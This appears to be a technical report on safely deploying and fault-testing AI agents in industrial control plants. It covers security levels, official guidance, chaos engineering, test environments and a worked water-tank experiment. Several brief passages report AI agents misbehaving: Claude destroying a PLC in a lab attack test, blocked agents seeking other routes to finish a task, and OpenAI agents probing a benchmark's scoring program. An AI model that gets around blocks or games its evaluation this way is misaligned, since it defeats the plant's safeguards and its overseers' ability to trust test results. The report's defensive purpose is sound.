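### Which security level fits an agent?

An agent that makes a mistake doesn't match any of the four levels. Its intent fits Level 1, which OT Security Notes describes as protection against unintentional errors. But the typical Level 1 violator has no attack skills and only makes a slip, such as opening the wrong screen, so a simple password prompt stops them. An agent that is blocked might try other ways to finish its task, using skills that the table lists at Level 3.

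PLCBench and Forescout's laboratory test, in which Claude accidentally destroyed a PLC, give some idea of those skills. Researchers told the models to attack in both tests, so the results don't show how often a maintenance agent would use such skills without being told to. Still, they show that an agent's lack of bad intentions doesn't justify weak protection.

The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends at least Level 2 for industrial products, because Level 1 covers only casual or coincidental access and misuse. For an agent's conduits, it seems sensible to base the level on what the agent could do if it pursued the wrong goal, which suggests Level 3 wherever the agent can write. The plant could save money by choosing a lower level for an agent that reads exported data through a diode, since that agent can't send anything back into the plant.

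Even Level 4 wouldn't solve the whole problem. Higher levels mainly make it harder to steal an account, forge a message or get around a firewall. The agent that confused two dates used its own account to send a permitted number, so even the strongest conduit would have delivered that number correctly.

### What official guidance permits

Three sets of government guidance published since December 2025 apply to the tank's agent, though none is binding. Of the three, only CISA's AI guidance is specifically about AI in plants. In it, CISA prefers one-way or brokered transfers that give the AI system no lasting access to the OT network. CISA also advises keeping a person in the loop and keeping language models out of safety decisions.

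The NCSC principles cover any connection to a plant. Before adding one, the plant's operator should write down why it is needed, what could go wrong and which senior manager is responsible. CISA's zero-trust guide assumes that an intruder is already inside the network, so being on the right network is not enough to get access. The table compares the three access patterns with this advice.

| Pattern | AI in OT (December 2025) | Secure connectivity (January 2026) | Zero trust in OT (April 2026) |
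|---|---|---|---|
| One-way export | Preferred | Preferred | Matches the advice that OT should push data out |
| Queued proposals | Fits, if recommendations go through the plant's normal process for approving changes | Fits, if the OT side fetches them | Fits, with a separate account and a record of its use |
| Bounded writes | Calls for caution, because problems can escalate before operators notice | Conflicts with one of the principles | Fits the advice on permissions for single data points |

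The conflict in the last row is about separation of duties. NCSC says that monitoring, analytics and business systems should observe and analyse but have no direct control over OT equipment. Using a broker only partly meets this principle, because the agent still chooses the setpoint even though the broker writes it. NCSC describes its principles as goals, not minimum requirements, so a plant could treat bounded writes as an exception, but it should record the reasons and have a manager accept the risk.

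NCSC also recommends that the plant have an isolation plan for removing access and test it regularly. At the tank, the operator could disconnect the broker and leave the one-way export running, since a diode can't carry anything back. The agent's last setpoint would remain in the PLC. Without the broker, that setpoint could have been 60 m, but the broker would have kept it between 5.5 and 6.5 m, so the operator would have time to decide what to do.

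For tasks that need wider access, CISA's zero-trust guide recommends granting it only when needed and for a limited time. It also recommends a second proof of identity for changes to the logic of critical systems, and notes that physical presence often serves as that proof. If somebody has to turn the PLC's key switch before a new program can load, the agent can't complete the change alone. The guide also warns that temporary access has to arrive quickly, or staff will find unapproved ways to do their work.

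CISA and its partners consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply IT's zero-trust methods wholesale to OT, because old controllers can't support many of them and an overly strict check could lock out an operator during an emergency. Plants therefore need a documented way to override access controls in an emergency. Only people should be able to use it, because an agent with an emergency account could bypass every restriction in the table of permitted flows.

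### Is following the standard enough?

*Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, a trade-magazine article by Labs, quotes Scott Reynolds, a former president of ISA, as saying that a plant following ISA/IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits allow only the communication that the plant has explicitly approved, so if a supplier has built AI into a control system, the conduit blocks it from communicating outside its zone unless the plant has approved that. He makes a similar argument about staff using public chatbots, which need an internet connection that an OT network shouldn't have.

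Others in the same article broadly agree. A marketing strategist at Rockwell Automation, which makes control systems, says that AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage security. The article also cites an IBM survey in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. This fits the view that basic measures would prevent many problems. But the breaches happened in company IT, and the 97% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations without a breach also lacked the controls.

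The opposing view is that the standard is necessary but insufficient. ISAGCA's guest post says segmentation needs further measures, chosen through a detailed risk assessment. CISA's zero-trust guide calls segmentation "not foolproof" because people can bridge isolated networks, misconfigure the virtual networks that keep groups of devices apart, or allow too much access. Neither comment is about AI, but another contributor to the article by Labs, from the access-control company Xona Systems, wants both isolation from production equipment and human approval of any change that AI recommends for critical infrastructure.

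These positions conflict less than they seem to. Reynolds is discussing whether AI inside a product can communicate with the outside, and his argument is strong for that case. It also works well for one-way export, where the main danger is a connection that shouldn't exist. It is much weaker for an agent with permission to write, because a wrong command would travel through a flow the plant has explicitly allowed. His argument also depends on the plant following the standard, even after staff add new tools and suppliers update old ones.

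*How ISA/IEC 62443 and AI Enhance Security in OT Environments* (Costa, 2024), an ISA-connected column by an employee of the network supplier Moxa, recommends using AI for defence, to detect intruders and, in predefined cases, to respond without a person. A system that can block traffic between two zones can also cut off the tank's alarm by mistake, so it needs its own zone and limits, like the agent that writes setpoints.

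## What can chaos engineering test, and which of its rules fail in a plant?

Engineers design limits, trips and firewalls for the failures they have foreseen. To find the ones they haven't, they can cause faults on purpose and watch what happens. The best-known method of this kind in software is chaos engineering, which Netflix developed. Some of its rules work only if a failed experiment does little harm and engineers can reverse its effects.

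Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers while customers are watching. It runs only during working hours so that engineers can respond quickly. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned the practice into a general method, defined as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production, when real customers are using it.

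One of their examples is the service that records where a viewer stopped watching. Netflix judges its overall health by how many people start a video each second, and the engineers predict that losing this service won't change that number much. They make the service fail for a small group of customers, leave a second group alone and compare the rates at which the two groups start videos. If the rates differ, the engineers have found a weakness.

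Basiri and colleagues give four rules: build a hypothesis around normal behaviour, vary real-world events, run experiments in production, and automate them. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement last updated in March 2019, adds a fifth, to minimise the "blast radius", the part of the system an experiment can harm.

### The rules at the tank

In a plant, the first rule needs a different measure of normal behaviour. Konstantinou, Stergiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Chaos Engineering for Enhanced Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed the method for industrial control and knew of no earlier use there. Following Netflix, they judge a chemical plant by its output, such as product yield, and deliberately leave out temperature and pressure. But yield can stay normal while a reactor heats up towards its limit. Similarly, the tank would still supply customers with the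 level at 8.5 m and the alarm sounding.

A plant's hypothesis should therefore include how close the process will come to the hazard. For example, engineers might predict that if the level reading freezes for 15 minutes, customers still get their liquid and the tank stays at least 30 minutes from overflowing. With the standard surplus, that means keeping the level at or below 7 m.

Netflix can also compare two groups of customers at the same moment, but a plant with one tank has no second tank to compare it with. Comparing today's test with yesterday's normal operation gives weaker evidence, because demand may have changed. A simulator solves this problem because it can run twice from the same starting state, once with the fault and once without.

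The rule about realistic events works well in a plant. Basiri and colleagues suggest looking at past outages, and a plant has maintenance logs, call-outs and near misses to draw on. At Buncefield, where the gauge kept sticking, a frozen reading would have been an obvious event to test. But logs contain only what has already happened, so *Principles of Chaos Engineering* advises choosing events by potential impact as well as by frequency.

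Basiri and colleagues reasonably argue for testing in production on the grounds that no test system reproduces everything. Artificial customers, for instance, behave differently from real ones. Test systems for plants have the same limit. When an experiment goes wrong, Netflix can stop injecting the fault and its customers' requests start working again, but stopping an experiment at the tank doesn't remove the extra liquid or undo an overflow.

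*Minimize Blast Radius*, an O'Reilly book chapter by Netflix engineers, reports that some of their tests spread to more customers than intended and needed an emergency stop. It also notes that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source for the coolant pumps. Flaws in the reactor's design also contributed, but the test put the reactor in a state where those flaws mattered.

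Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that production experiments are too risky for industrial control, which depends on constant availability. Even in software, the rule to experiment in production seems less established than its place in the list suggests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of how software teams use chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources that covered the rule.

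A live experiment is easiest to justify when the faulty component has no write path. In shadow mode, an agent runs on live data while a program records its outputs without executing them. Engineers can freeze the level in the agent's copy of the data and see what setpoint it would have sent, while the PLC and the operator still receive the true level. Any fault that could move the valve needs much stricter conditions, including an assessment of its possible physical effects and rules for stopping the experiment.

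The rule about automating experiments also applies only in part. Netflix changes its software hundreds of times a day, so test results soon go out of date. The tank's PLC rarely changes, but the agent's model may change often, so it makes sense to repeat the agent's tests automatically on a simulator whenever the supplier replaces the model. A new pump may also be a reason to repeat them, because of the drift CISA warns about. Automatic experiments on the live tank are a bad idea, because one could start when a delivery has arrived early or an alarm is out for repair.

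Minimising the blast radius, meaning the harm an experiment can do, matters even more in a plant than in software. Netflix does this by exposing only a few customers to each experiment, but a single tank can't be divided that way. The limits have to be physical, such as a closed hand valve or a tank level low enough that the worst outcome is harmless.

### What plants already test

Plants injected faults long before Netflix existed. To get a safety controller certified, its maker corrupts a stored value or cuts an internal signal to show that the controller detects the fault and goes to a safe state. In a factory acceptance test, the supplier demonstrates a new control system before delivery, usually with simulated inputs. A site acceptance test repeats the important checks after installation, with the real wiring and instruments. Technicians later run proof tests, in which they trigger a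 trip to reveal hidden faults. Grid operators also rehearse restarting a network after a blackout.

In most of these tests, the engineers know the right answer beforehand, for example that the trip's valve must close when the level signal passes 9 m. Konstantinou and colleagues contrast this true-or-false approach with chaos engineering, which looks for states of the whole system that operators didn't know about. They slightly overstate the contrast, since a chaos hypothesis also turns out true or false, and Basiri and colleagues concede that their concepts aren't fundamentally new.

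The tests differ mainly in what they cover. An acceptance test can show that the tank's alarm sounds, and another can show that the operator's screen recovers after a login failure. Neither shows what the operator does if, within five minutes, the level reading freezes, an agent attributes the flat line to routine maintenance, and the login server locks the screen. Each fault is ordinary, but the three may never have occurred together at the plant. The outcome also depends on how the agent and the operator respond to each other, which no PLC specification describes.

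Chaos experiments can't replace the older tests. Suppose engineers inject 50 faults, the level reaches 9 m in three of the experiments, and the trip closes the inlet correctly each time. Three successes are far too little evidence for the trip's claimed 0.01 probability of failure on demand. Using these experiments alone, the engineers would need about 300 successful trips in a row to be 95% confident that the probability is no higher than 0.01.

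### Faults worth injecting into an agent

Konstantinou and colleagues list faults in the equipment around the process, such as a restarted PLC, a failed sensor or a router that takes part of the network offline. When an agent is connected, faults can also occur in what it reads, what other agents tell it and what it knows about its own actions.

| Fault | At the example tank | Question it answers |
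|---|---|---|
| Frozen reading | The level stays at 6 m while inflow exceeds outflow | Does the agent compare the level with the flows? |
| Wrong unit | A delivery of 300 barrels (48 m³) arrives as "300", and the agent expects cubic metres | Does the agent question a number without a unit? |
| Delayed reply | A level reading arrives 20 minutes late | Does the agent check how old a reading is? |
| False message | Another agent reports that the sensor reads 1.5 m too high | Does the agent look for evidence before acting? |
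| Incomplete message | "7 m until 18:00" arrives as "7 m" | Does the agent ask for the end time? |
| Lost connection | The link drops after the agent requests a setpoint but before it gets a confirmation | Does the agent find out what happened before trying again? |
| Replaced model | The supplier installs a new version, and engineers repeat the other six tests | Do the old results still hold? |

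Engineers should also record what the broker and the operator do in each test, because the system as a whole can pass a test that the agent fails. For example, an agent misled by the wrong unit might request 7 m for a delivery that lowers the level by only 48 cm, and the broker would reject the request because its limit is 6.5 m.

Because an agent's behaviour varies, each test needs more than one run. If an agent passes 20 runs out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, while 300 passes out of 300 would lower that limit to 1%. Tests that compare an old model with a new one should inject the same faults at the same moments for both. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this with a fixed schedule of faults for every method it compares. It also sets the chance of a fault for each step,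 so longer tasks are harder. At 10% a step, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault, and a 20-step task has an 88% chance.

### What the studies have found

The proposal by Konstantinou and colleagues includes a detailed example but no measured results. In the example, heavy traffic jams a router at a simulated chemical plant, so the control room gets its readings late although nothing appears disconnected. The reactor warms up and the yield falls.

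*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) also only proposes the method, in this case for language-model agents. It is the plan for a doctoral project due to end in December 2028, and its only result so far was a literature review. *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering principles to evaluate such agents. Several studies with results followed within the year.

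Mazumder and Lia's most useful finding for a plant, in *AgentCheck* (2026), is that agents cope better with obvious faults than with subtle ones. They recorded an agent's normal run, then replayed the same tool responses with one changed. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios. On average, the agents handled 8.6 out of ten time-outs correctly but only five out of ten cases of stale data. When asked for India's current population, three of the five agents presented a figure from the 2011 census as current, even though the year was in the tool response.

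Retrying raised the weakest agent's score on time-outs from three out of ten to ten out of ten. On stale data, no fix that Mazumder and Lia tried raised its score above about four out of ten. That makes sense at the tank, where rereading a stuck gauge returns 6 m again.

Incomplete messages are similarly hard to notice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of more than 29,000 runs, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages between agents. Among failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, but zero when the final handoff of evidence was lost or missed its deadline. According to the project page for AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool, cutting replies short did the most damage, and attempts to diagnose this fault were right only 4.3% of the time.

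Larger models don't necessarily tolerate tool faults better. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a program to delay, drop or alter the replies that agents got from their tools, with a mix of faults taken from public bug reports. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. The two models come from the same family, so this is narrow evidence about size. The test was also harsh, because people mostly report persistent faults, and 91% of the injected faults, once triggered, recurred on every later call they applied to.

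Results seem to conflict on whether the model or the arrangement of agents matters more. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, changing the arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued less than 5%. In *AgentCheck*, one model scored 96 out of 120 under each of two arrangements, while scores across models ranged from 77 to 105.

A likely explanation is that the studies removed different things. The census year was still in the response, so a better model could detect it. Zhou and colleagues often removed information altogether, and their most successful arrangement sent an undamaged copy of the evidence along a second path. At the tank, a better model might detect that a frozen level contradicts the flow readings, but only if the agent receives those readings.

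The lost connection is a different problem, because the agent may not know whether its action took effect. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software partway through changes to a simple database and replayed its requests. Without safeguards, 117 of 200 trials ended with the same change made more than once. None did with the full set of safeguards, which included a unique identifier for each action, stored by the database, and a log that the software kept before and after acting.

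When Xu turned off the step that checks the database for what had happened, there were no duplicates, but all 100 crashes after a completed change left the agent uncertain of the outcome. The full version had about a seventh of the throughput of the simplest one, which would hardly matter for an agent that changes a setpoint a few times a day.

If an agent sends the command "raise the level by 1 m" twice, the tank goes from 6 m to its 8 m alarm. Sending "set the level to 7 m" twice has the same effect as sending it once, but even that command isn't always safe to repeat. If the operator has changed the setpoint back to 6 m in the meantime, a late retry undoes that decision. The agent should therefore read the current setpoint and find out who last changed it before retrying.

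There is less evidence about combinations of faults, although they are one of the main reasons to use chaos engineering. Mazumder and Lia injected one fault at a time. AgentChaos reports a loss of up to 86 percentage points under combined faults, compared with 62 when a single fault recurred on every call. *MA-Mesh* (2026) combines crashed agents, altered instructions and corrupted messages, but draws each independently. In a plant, one failed network switch could freeze the readings and break the agent's connection at once, so engineers should also inject faults that share a cause.

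All of these agent studies used digital tasks such as coding, web work and database updates, and the proposal for plants includes no measurements. PLCBench's equipment, in which real PLCs control simulated tanks, could help provide them if researchers gave the agents ordinary work and injected faults instead of asking them to attack.

### How far a test environment can be trusted

A digital twin is a running software model of a particular plant, and engineers keep it updated with the plant's data. Digital twins, simpler simulators, shadow mode, and hardware-in-the-loop tests like PLCBench each leave out something different.

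| Environment | What is real | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulator | The agent | Faults in controllers, networks and instruments |
| Digital twin | The agent and recent plant data | The same, and behaviour outside the range of the data |
| Hardware in the loop | The agent, the controllers and their network | Valves, pumps, sensors and the process itself |
| Shadow mode | The agent and the live plant's data | The effects of the agent's own actions |

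Software simulators are cheap and safe. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* describes one in which agents look for security weaknesses in an imitation of a small reactor's control network, with no connection to a working plant. The controllers are also software, which is enough to test whether an agent requests a dangerous change. But such a simulator would probably not have predicted the failure at Browns Ferry, where network traffic locked up particular drive controllers. It could also miss damage like that to the PLC Claude disabled in Forescout's laboratory, because a simulated PLC can restart from a clean copy.

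Konstantinou and colleagues therefore prefer hardware-in-the-loop testing, with as many real devices as possible and only the sensors, actuators and machinery simulated. They add that engineers must check separately whether any weakness found this way also exists in the real plant or comes from the test equipment. A test-bed can also hide a weakness that the plant does have, which is more dangerous because nobody then has a reason to look for it.

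A digital twin can fit the plant's records very well and still be wrong about important conditions that the records don't cover. Suppose engineers tune a model of a tank on two years of data in which the level stayed between 5 and 7.5 m. The data doesn't cover a level of 9.5 m, but for a tank with straight sides this hardly matters, because each metre holds 100 m³ all the way up. A reactor's behaviour is harder to predict outside the recorded range. In the chemical process that Konstantinou and colleagues use, the normal temperature limit is 150°C and the shutdown limit is 175°C, so a model tuned on normal operation would have to extrapolate between the two.

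Simulated instruments can also have too little noise. A real level reading usually flickers by a few millimetres, so a perfectly flat line suggests that the gauge has stuck. If the simulated level never flickers, the agent lacks this clue and may do worse than it would in the plant.

Engineers like to run simulations faster than real life, but this also distorts the test, because the language model takes just as long to reply. If the tank runs at ten times real speed, a reply that takes 30 seconds arrives after five minutes of tank time. In the standard fault, the level would have risen 50 cm by then instead of 5 cm. The simulator has to run in real time or adjust for the delay, and real PLCs keep their own clocks anyway. At 40 minutes a run, testing all 21 pairs of the seven faults 300 times each would take 175 days on one test-bed, so engineers have to choose which combinations to try.

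Shadow mode has none of these problems with data or time, but the tank doesn't respond to the agent. If the agent requests 6.5 m and the level stays at 6 m because nothing executes the request, the agent may conclude that the valve is stuck. From then on, the test shows how the agent handles an imaginary fault. Shadow mode is most reliable for the first decision after each change in the data, and least reliable for long sequences in which the agent's decisions depend on the results of its earlier actions.

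People are the hardest part to reproduce. An operator in an exercise expects something to go wrong, and a session with 20 requests can't recreate the habit of approving thousands of harmless ones. Agents may also react to being tested, as OpenAI's did when they investigated how ExploitGym's scoring program worked. A good result in an exercise is therefore weak evidence of what would happen on a quiet night shift, but an operator's failure is a serious warning because the operator was expecting trouble.

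## How can a fault-injection experiment be run without endangering anyone?

Before engineers inject a fault, they can work out every physical state it could lead to and how bad each would be. They use this physical impact assessment to decide where the experiment may take place. A frozen level reading is harmless in a simulator, but on a live tank of petrol it could contribute to an overflow like the one at Buncefield.

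### The physical impact assessment

Much of the method already exists in work on deliberate attacks. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), which assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. According to *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), a team first agrees on how much damage the organisation could bear and which systems to examine. It lists the physical events that would exceed this limit, including ones that resemble past human errors or natural disasters, and removes those that nobody could cause by digital means. It then scores the remaining events by their consequences, without considering likelihood.

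When planning an experiment, engineers can treat the agent as the attacker and assume it does the worst thing its permissions allow. They don't need to know how likely the agent is to go wrong, which is often what the experiment is meant to find out. The assumption will rule out some tests that would have caused no harm, but engineers can usually run those in a safer setting.

The assessment starts by listing all the equipment the fault could affect, directly or through other software and people. Freeman and colleagues' method includes searching for "unverified trust" between systems. At the tank, one example would be an optimiser that accepts the historian's readings without checking them.

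For each item on the list, the engineers ask what would happen if there were too much or too little of it, or if it came too early or too late. They are following the method of a hazard and operability study, which Bhole and colleagues describe as work for a team from several disciplines. The table lists some answers for the tank.

| Equipment | Too much | Too little | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
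| Inlet valve opens | Tank overfills | Tank runs low | Liquid enters while a drain is open | Delivery pump runs dry |
| Delivery pump runs | Tank empties and the pump overheats | Customer runs short | Pressure rises against a closed valve | Customer runs short |
| Alarm sounds | Operator stops trusting it | Operator gets no warning | Operator looks for a fault that hasn't happened | Operator has less time |

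The engineers then rate the worst credible outcome, assuming that every safeguard that depends on the agent has failed. Ordinary hazard studies don't quite do this. They generally consider unintentional causes, such as human error or failed equipment, according to *Cybersecurity Consideration in Process Hazard Analysis* (Cormier and Ng, 2018). An agent's mistake is also unintentional, but it can defeat several safeguards at once, which random equipment failures rarely do.

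ISA has published a procedure for assessing attacks in which reviewers search the hazard study for scenarios where the initiating event and all the barriers are "hackable". At the tank, the equivalent question is whether the agent's account, data or messages could disable a safeguard. Starting from the hazard study can also save money. *Leveraging Existing PHA Studies to Assess Cybersecurity Risk* (2021) criticises reviews that start from the control hardware, because they often call for more protection than the possible hazards justify.

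Freeman and colleagues score each event's impact as 0 (none), 1 (low), 3 (medium) or 5 (high) on criteria such as safety, cost and outage length. They also consider whether people can trust the system again after restoring it, which is easy to overlook in a test. If somebody forgets to remove the software that froze the tank's reading, the plant resumes operation with that reading still frozen.

Finally, the engineers compare settings. The next table compares them for a fault in which only the agent receives a frozen level reading, assuming the tank normally holds petrol. The scores are illustrative.

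| Setting | Worst credible outcome | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Live tank, agent can reprogram the PLC and the trip | Petrol overflows and may explode | 5 |
| Live tank, agent can write any setpoint | The trip has to stop the filling at 9 m | 3 |
| Live tank, agent writes through the broker | The level settles at 6.5 m | 1 |
| Isolated tank, filled with water by a small pump | Water spills into the bund | 1 |
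| Shadow mode | A wrong number in a log | 0 |

A cautious plant might allow only tests that score 1 or less. That would exclude the test in the second row, even though the trip would probably work. The trip fails one time in 100, so over 100 tests that relied on it, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

If no realistic setting qualifies, the engineers can change the equipment. ISA describes a security review that recommends safeguards that are inherently safe against cyberattack, instead of high security levels. Marszal's *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack* gives examples such as pipes that withstand more pressure than the pump can produce and a trip built from analogue electronics. For an experiment on the tank, a pump too small to fill it quickly would serve the same purpose.

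### Five settings, from simulator to live plant

CISA advises plants to test AI on dedicated test infrastructure first, then on more realistic equipment such as hardware in the loop, and in production only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere. It doesn't say how much is sufficient, so each plant has to set its own conditions for moving to the next stage. Plants should set them before the first test, because people are tempted to relax a condition that an agent has just failed. The sequence below adds an isolated rig and splits production into two steps.

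| Setting | Conditions for starting |
|---|---|
| Simulation | The engineers have written down a hypothesis, and the test computer has no route to the plant |
| Hardware in the loop | The simulator runs produced no unexplained dangerous request, and the plant can spare the controllers |
| Isolated rig | The worst outcome scores 1 or less, and the team has rehearsed stopping the test |
| Shadow mode on live data | Every attempt to write from the agent's account fails, and operators can't see the agent's outputs |
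| Bounded writes on the live plant | The broker rejects every forbidden command in a trial, the alarm and trip have passed recent tests, and the plant is running steadily |

The controllers have to be spares because an agent can destroy one, as Claude did in Forescout's laboratory. The isolated rig is useful because real liquids and machines behave in ways that a simulator's designers may have left out. For example, when foam in protein samples caused errors, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to recognize that the problem was physical and not a software bug. Foam can also mislead some types of level sensor, but an agent would not encounter this in a simulated tank unless the designers had included foam. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed a standard for connecting agents to laboratory and factory equipment. The standard's software includes enforced safety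 limits, and Anthropic said it was still developing further safety evaluations for the standard with its partners.

In shadow mode, the agent's outputs have to stay hidden from operators, because an operator who acts on one could change the physical process. Shadow mode is physically safer than the test rig, so a plant could run both at the same time. When the agent is allowed to make bounded writes, the plant should avoid testing during startups and shift changes and have an extra person in the control room.

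Operators can also return an agent to an earlier stage, such as when the supplier replaces its model. CISA advises plants to set thresholds for returning control to non-AI systems. For example, after rejecting three requests in an hour, the tank's broker could refuse all further requests until a person finds the reason.

### Who can stop the test, and what stays untouched

A test on real equipment needs at least three people. The test leader injects the fault and can remove it. The operator runs the tank from the control room and can end the test without giving a reason. A technician stands beside the tank, reads a separate gauge, and can close a valve by hand. Any of them can stop the test alone, but all three must agree to restart it.

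The means of stopping the experiment must not depend on anything under test. If the experiment floods a network with traffic, for example, the leader can't rely on that network to end it. The team should also try every stop control beforehand and watch the pump halt, because at Buncefield the emergency stop button on the screen was not connected to anything. The fault-injection software should remove the fault automatically if it loses contact with the leader's computer.

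The experiment leaves the safety system unchanged and in service. Nobody injects a fault into the trip's sensor, logic or valve, gives the agent a route to them, or bypasses the trip to avoid a shutdown. The 8 m alarm, the operator's screen and the operator's commands to the PLC also stay as they are. Any test that needs one of these to fail should be run in a simulator.

### A worked experiment with water

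Suppose the engineers want to know what an agent does if its level reading freezes while it is filling the tank. They take the tank out of service, clean it and fill it with water to 6 m. They close the outlet and the main inlet by hand and lock both valves. More water can enter only through a test pump that delivers at most 60 m³ an hour, so the level can't rise faster than 1 cm a minute. Water weighs about a third more than petrol, so the engineers also have to confirm that the tank and its foundation can carry it.

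The operator starts the pump, and the agent's task is to stop it at 7.5 m. The broker accepts only the stop command from the agent. In a control run, the agent receives the true level and should stop the pump after 150 minutes. In the fault run, the agent's level reading stays at 6 m, but its flow readings remain correct. The people, the alarm and the trip receive the true level in both runs.

The hypothesis is that the agent will notice that the level reading contradicts the flow, stop the pump and report the faulty reading within the 50 minutes it takes the true level to reach 6.5 m.

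The abort rule protects the tank if the hypothesis is wrong. The team needs 10 minutes to detect a problem, decide what to do and close the valve. The team aborts when the tank is 20 minutes from reaching the alarm level, twice the time needed, which leaves time for a second attempt if the first one fails.

| Rate of rise | Time to the 8 m alarm at the start | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m a minute (600 m³ an hour) | 20 minutes | Refuse the test, because it would begin at the abort limit |
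| 0.01 m a minute (60 m³ an hour) | 200 minutes | Run the test for up to 180 minutes, until the level reaches 7.8 m |

If the team starts responding at 7.8 m and the valve closes 10 minutes later, the level stops at 7.9 m and the alarm never sounds. Even if nobody acted and the trip also failed, the water would take another 220 minutes to overflow.

The calculation has to use the fastest possible rate, even if the measured rate is slower. If only the PLC were holding the main inlet shut, a fault could open it and add the standard surplus, so the team would have to refuse the test. The slower rate is valid only because the valve is locked. The team should also time its response in a rehearsal. If closing the valve takes 14 minutes instead of 10, the abort limit becomes 28 minutes and the test must end at 7.72 m.

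During each run, the team records the true level, the readings the agent received, its messages and commands, and the moment the pump stopped.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The agent stops the pump and reports the reading before 6.5 m | The hypothesis holds for this fault at this rate |
| It stops the pump in time but reports nothing | The tank is safe, but nobody knows that the reading is faulty |
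| It stops the pump between 6.5 and 7.8 m | It responds, but too late for the hypothesis |
| The pump is still running at 7.8 m | The hypothesis is false, and the team aborts |
| It also reports a faulty reading in the control run | Its warning says little about whether the reading is wrong |
| The alarm sounds or the trip acts | The assessment was wrong, and testing stops until the team knows why |

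A clear pass doesn't show what prompted the agent to act. If it stops the pump after 50 minutes, it might have responded because the reading was half a metre too low, or because it compares levels and flows once every 50 minutes. The difference matters in the standard fault, where a half-metre mismatch appears after 5 minutes. An agent that responds to the mismatch would act early, but one that waits 50 minutes would act 10 minutes after the overflow. Repeating the test at 30 m³ an hour would help to distinguish the two, because an agent that responds to the mismatch should then take 100 minutes, while one that follows a timetable should still take 50.

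Each run lasts up to three hours, and somebody then has to drain as much as 180 m³ of water, so ten runs may be realistic. Even if the agent passed all ten, its failure rate could still be 26%. The runs are more useful for checking the simulator than for estimating that rate. If the agent responds at about the same water level in the simulator as in the real tank, the engineers have more reason to trust hundreds of simulated runs at 600 m³ an hour, the rate the abort rule forbids on the real tank.

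### The turbine test at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster shows what can happen when people continue a test after its starting conditions have changed. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The test was meant to improve safety, and the plant had run versions of it in earlier years.

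The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the official revision of the first international report, gives the sequence of events. At 2 pm on 25 April 1986, staff isolated the emergency core cooling system, an approved step meant, according to Nuclear Engineering International, to keep the system from starting needlessly. The electricity grid controller in Kiev then asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling still isolated.

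The procedure called for 700 MW of heat. Soon after midnight the power fell to 30 MW, and the staff could raise it only to 200 MW. They changed the procedure on the spot and began the test at 1.23 am. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later, and instruments registered a power surge within about three seconds.

The 1986 Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident blamed the operators almost entirely. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at the plant, told Nuclear Engineering International that he and his colleagues had collected information contradicting it. He then chaired a Soviet commission whose report contributed to the 1992 revision, which put much more weight on the reactor's design. More steam in the core could increase the power, and so could the control rods, briefly, as they started to move in. The shutdown itself was therefore probably a decisive factor.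 Engineers had discovered the rod problem at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

The revision also withdrew several accusations against the staff. For instance, no rule had banned running the reactor below 700 MW, and isolating the emergency cooling probably didn't affect the accident. But the IAEA condemned the unapproved changes to the procedure. It said that if a procedure doesn't work as planned, tests "should cease" while people evaluate any changes through a process prepared in advance.

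Some of the physics is still disputed. In an article for Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected the revised account of how boiling began. The IAEA itself says nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The lessons for running a test don't depend on resolving this dispute.

For the tank test, the team should write down the conditions for starting, such as a level of 6 m, a locked inlet and a working trip, and call off the test if any of them isn't met. After a delay, it should return everything to normal and begin the checks again. It should also check whether stopping the test could cause harm. Closing a valve while the test pump is still running could damage the pump, so the team should switch off the pump first.

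Steinberg's commission said it was wrong to treat the Chernobyl test as purely electrical, because the test changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with the reactor's protection. The commission wanted the designers and the regulator to approve such tests, although the rules of the time didn't require this. A plant could make a similar mistake by treating fault injection in an agent as only a software test. If the agent has a write path to the control system, the engineers responsible for the process should approve the test too.

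The abort rule works at the tank because the level rises at a steady rate, but some processes accelerate, as the reaction at Chernobyl did. A reactor might take an hour to warm by 10 degrees and then a minute to warm by the next 10. Engineers would have to calculate the abort point from the fastest simulated run, and if people couldn't respond in time, the experiment would have to stay in the simulator.

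### Test environments with an open door

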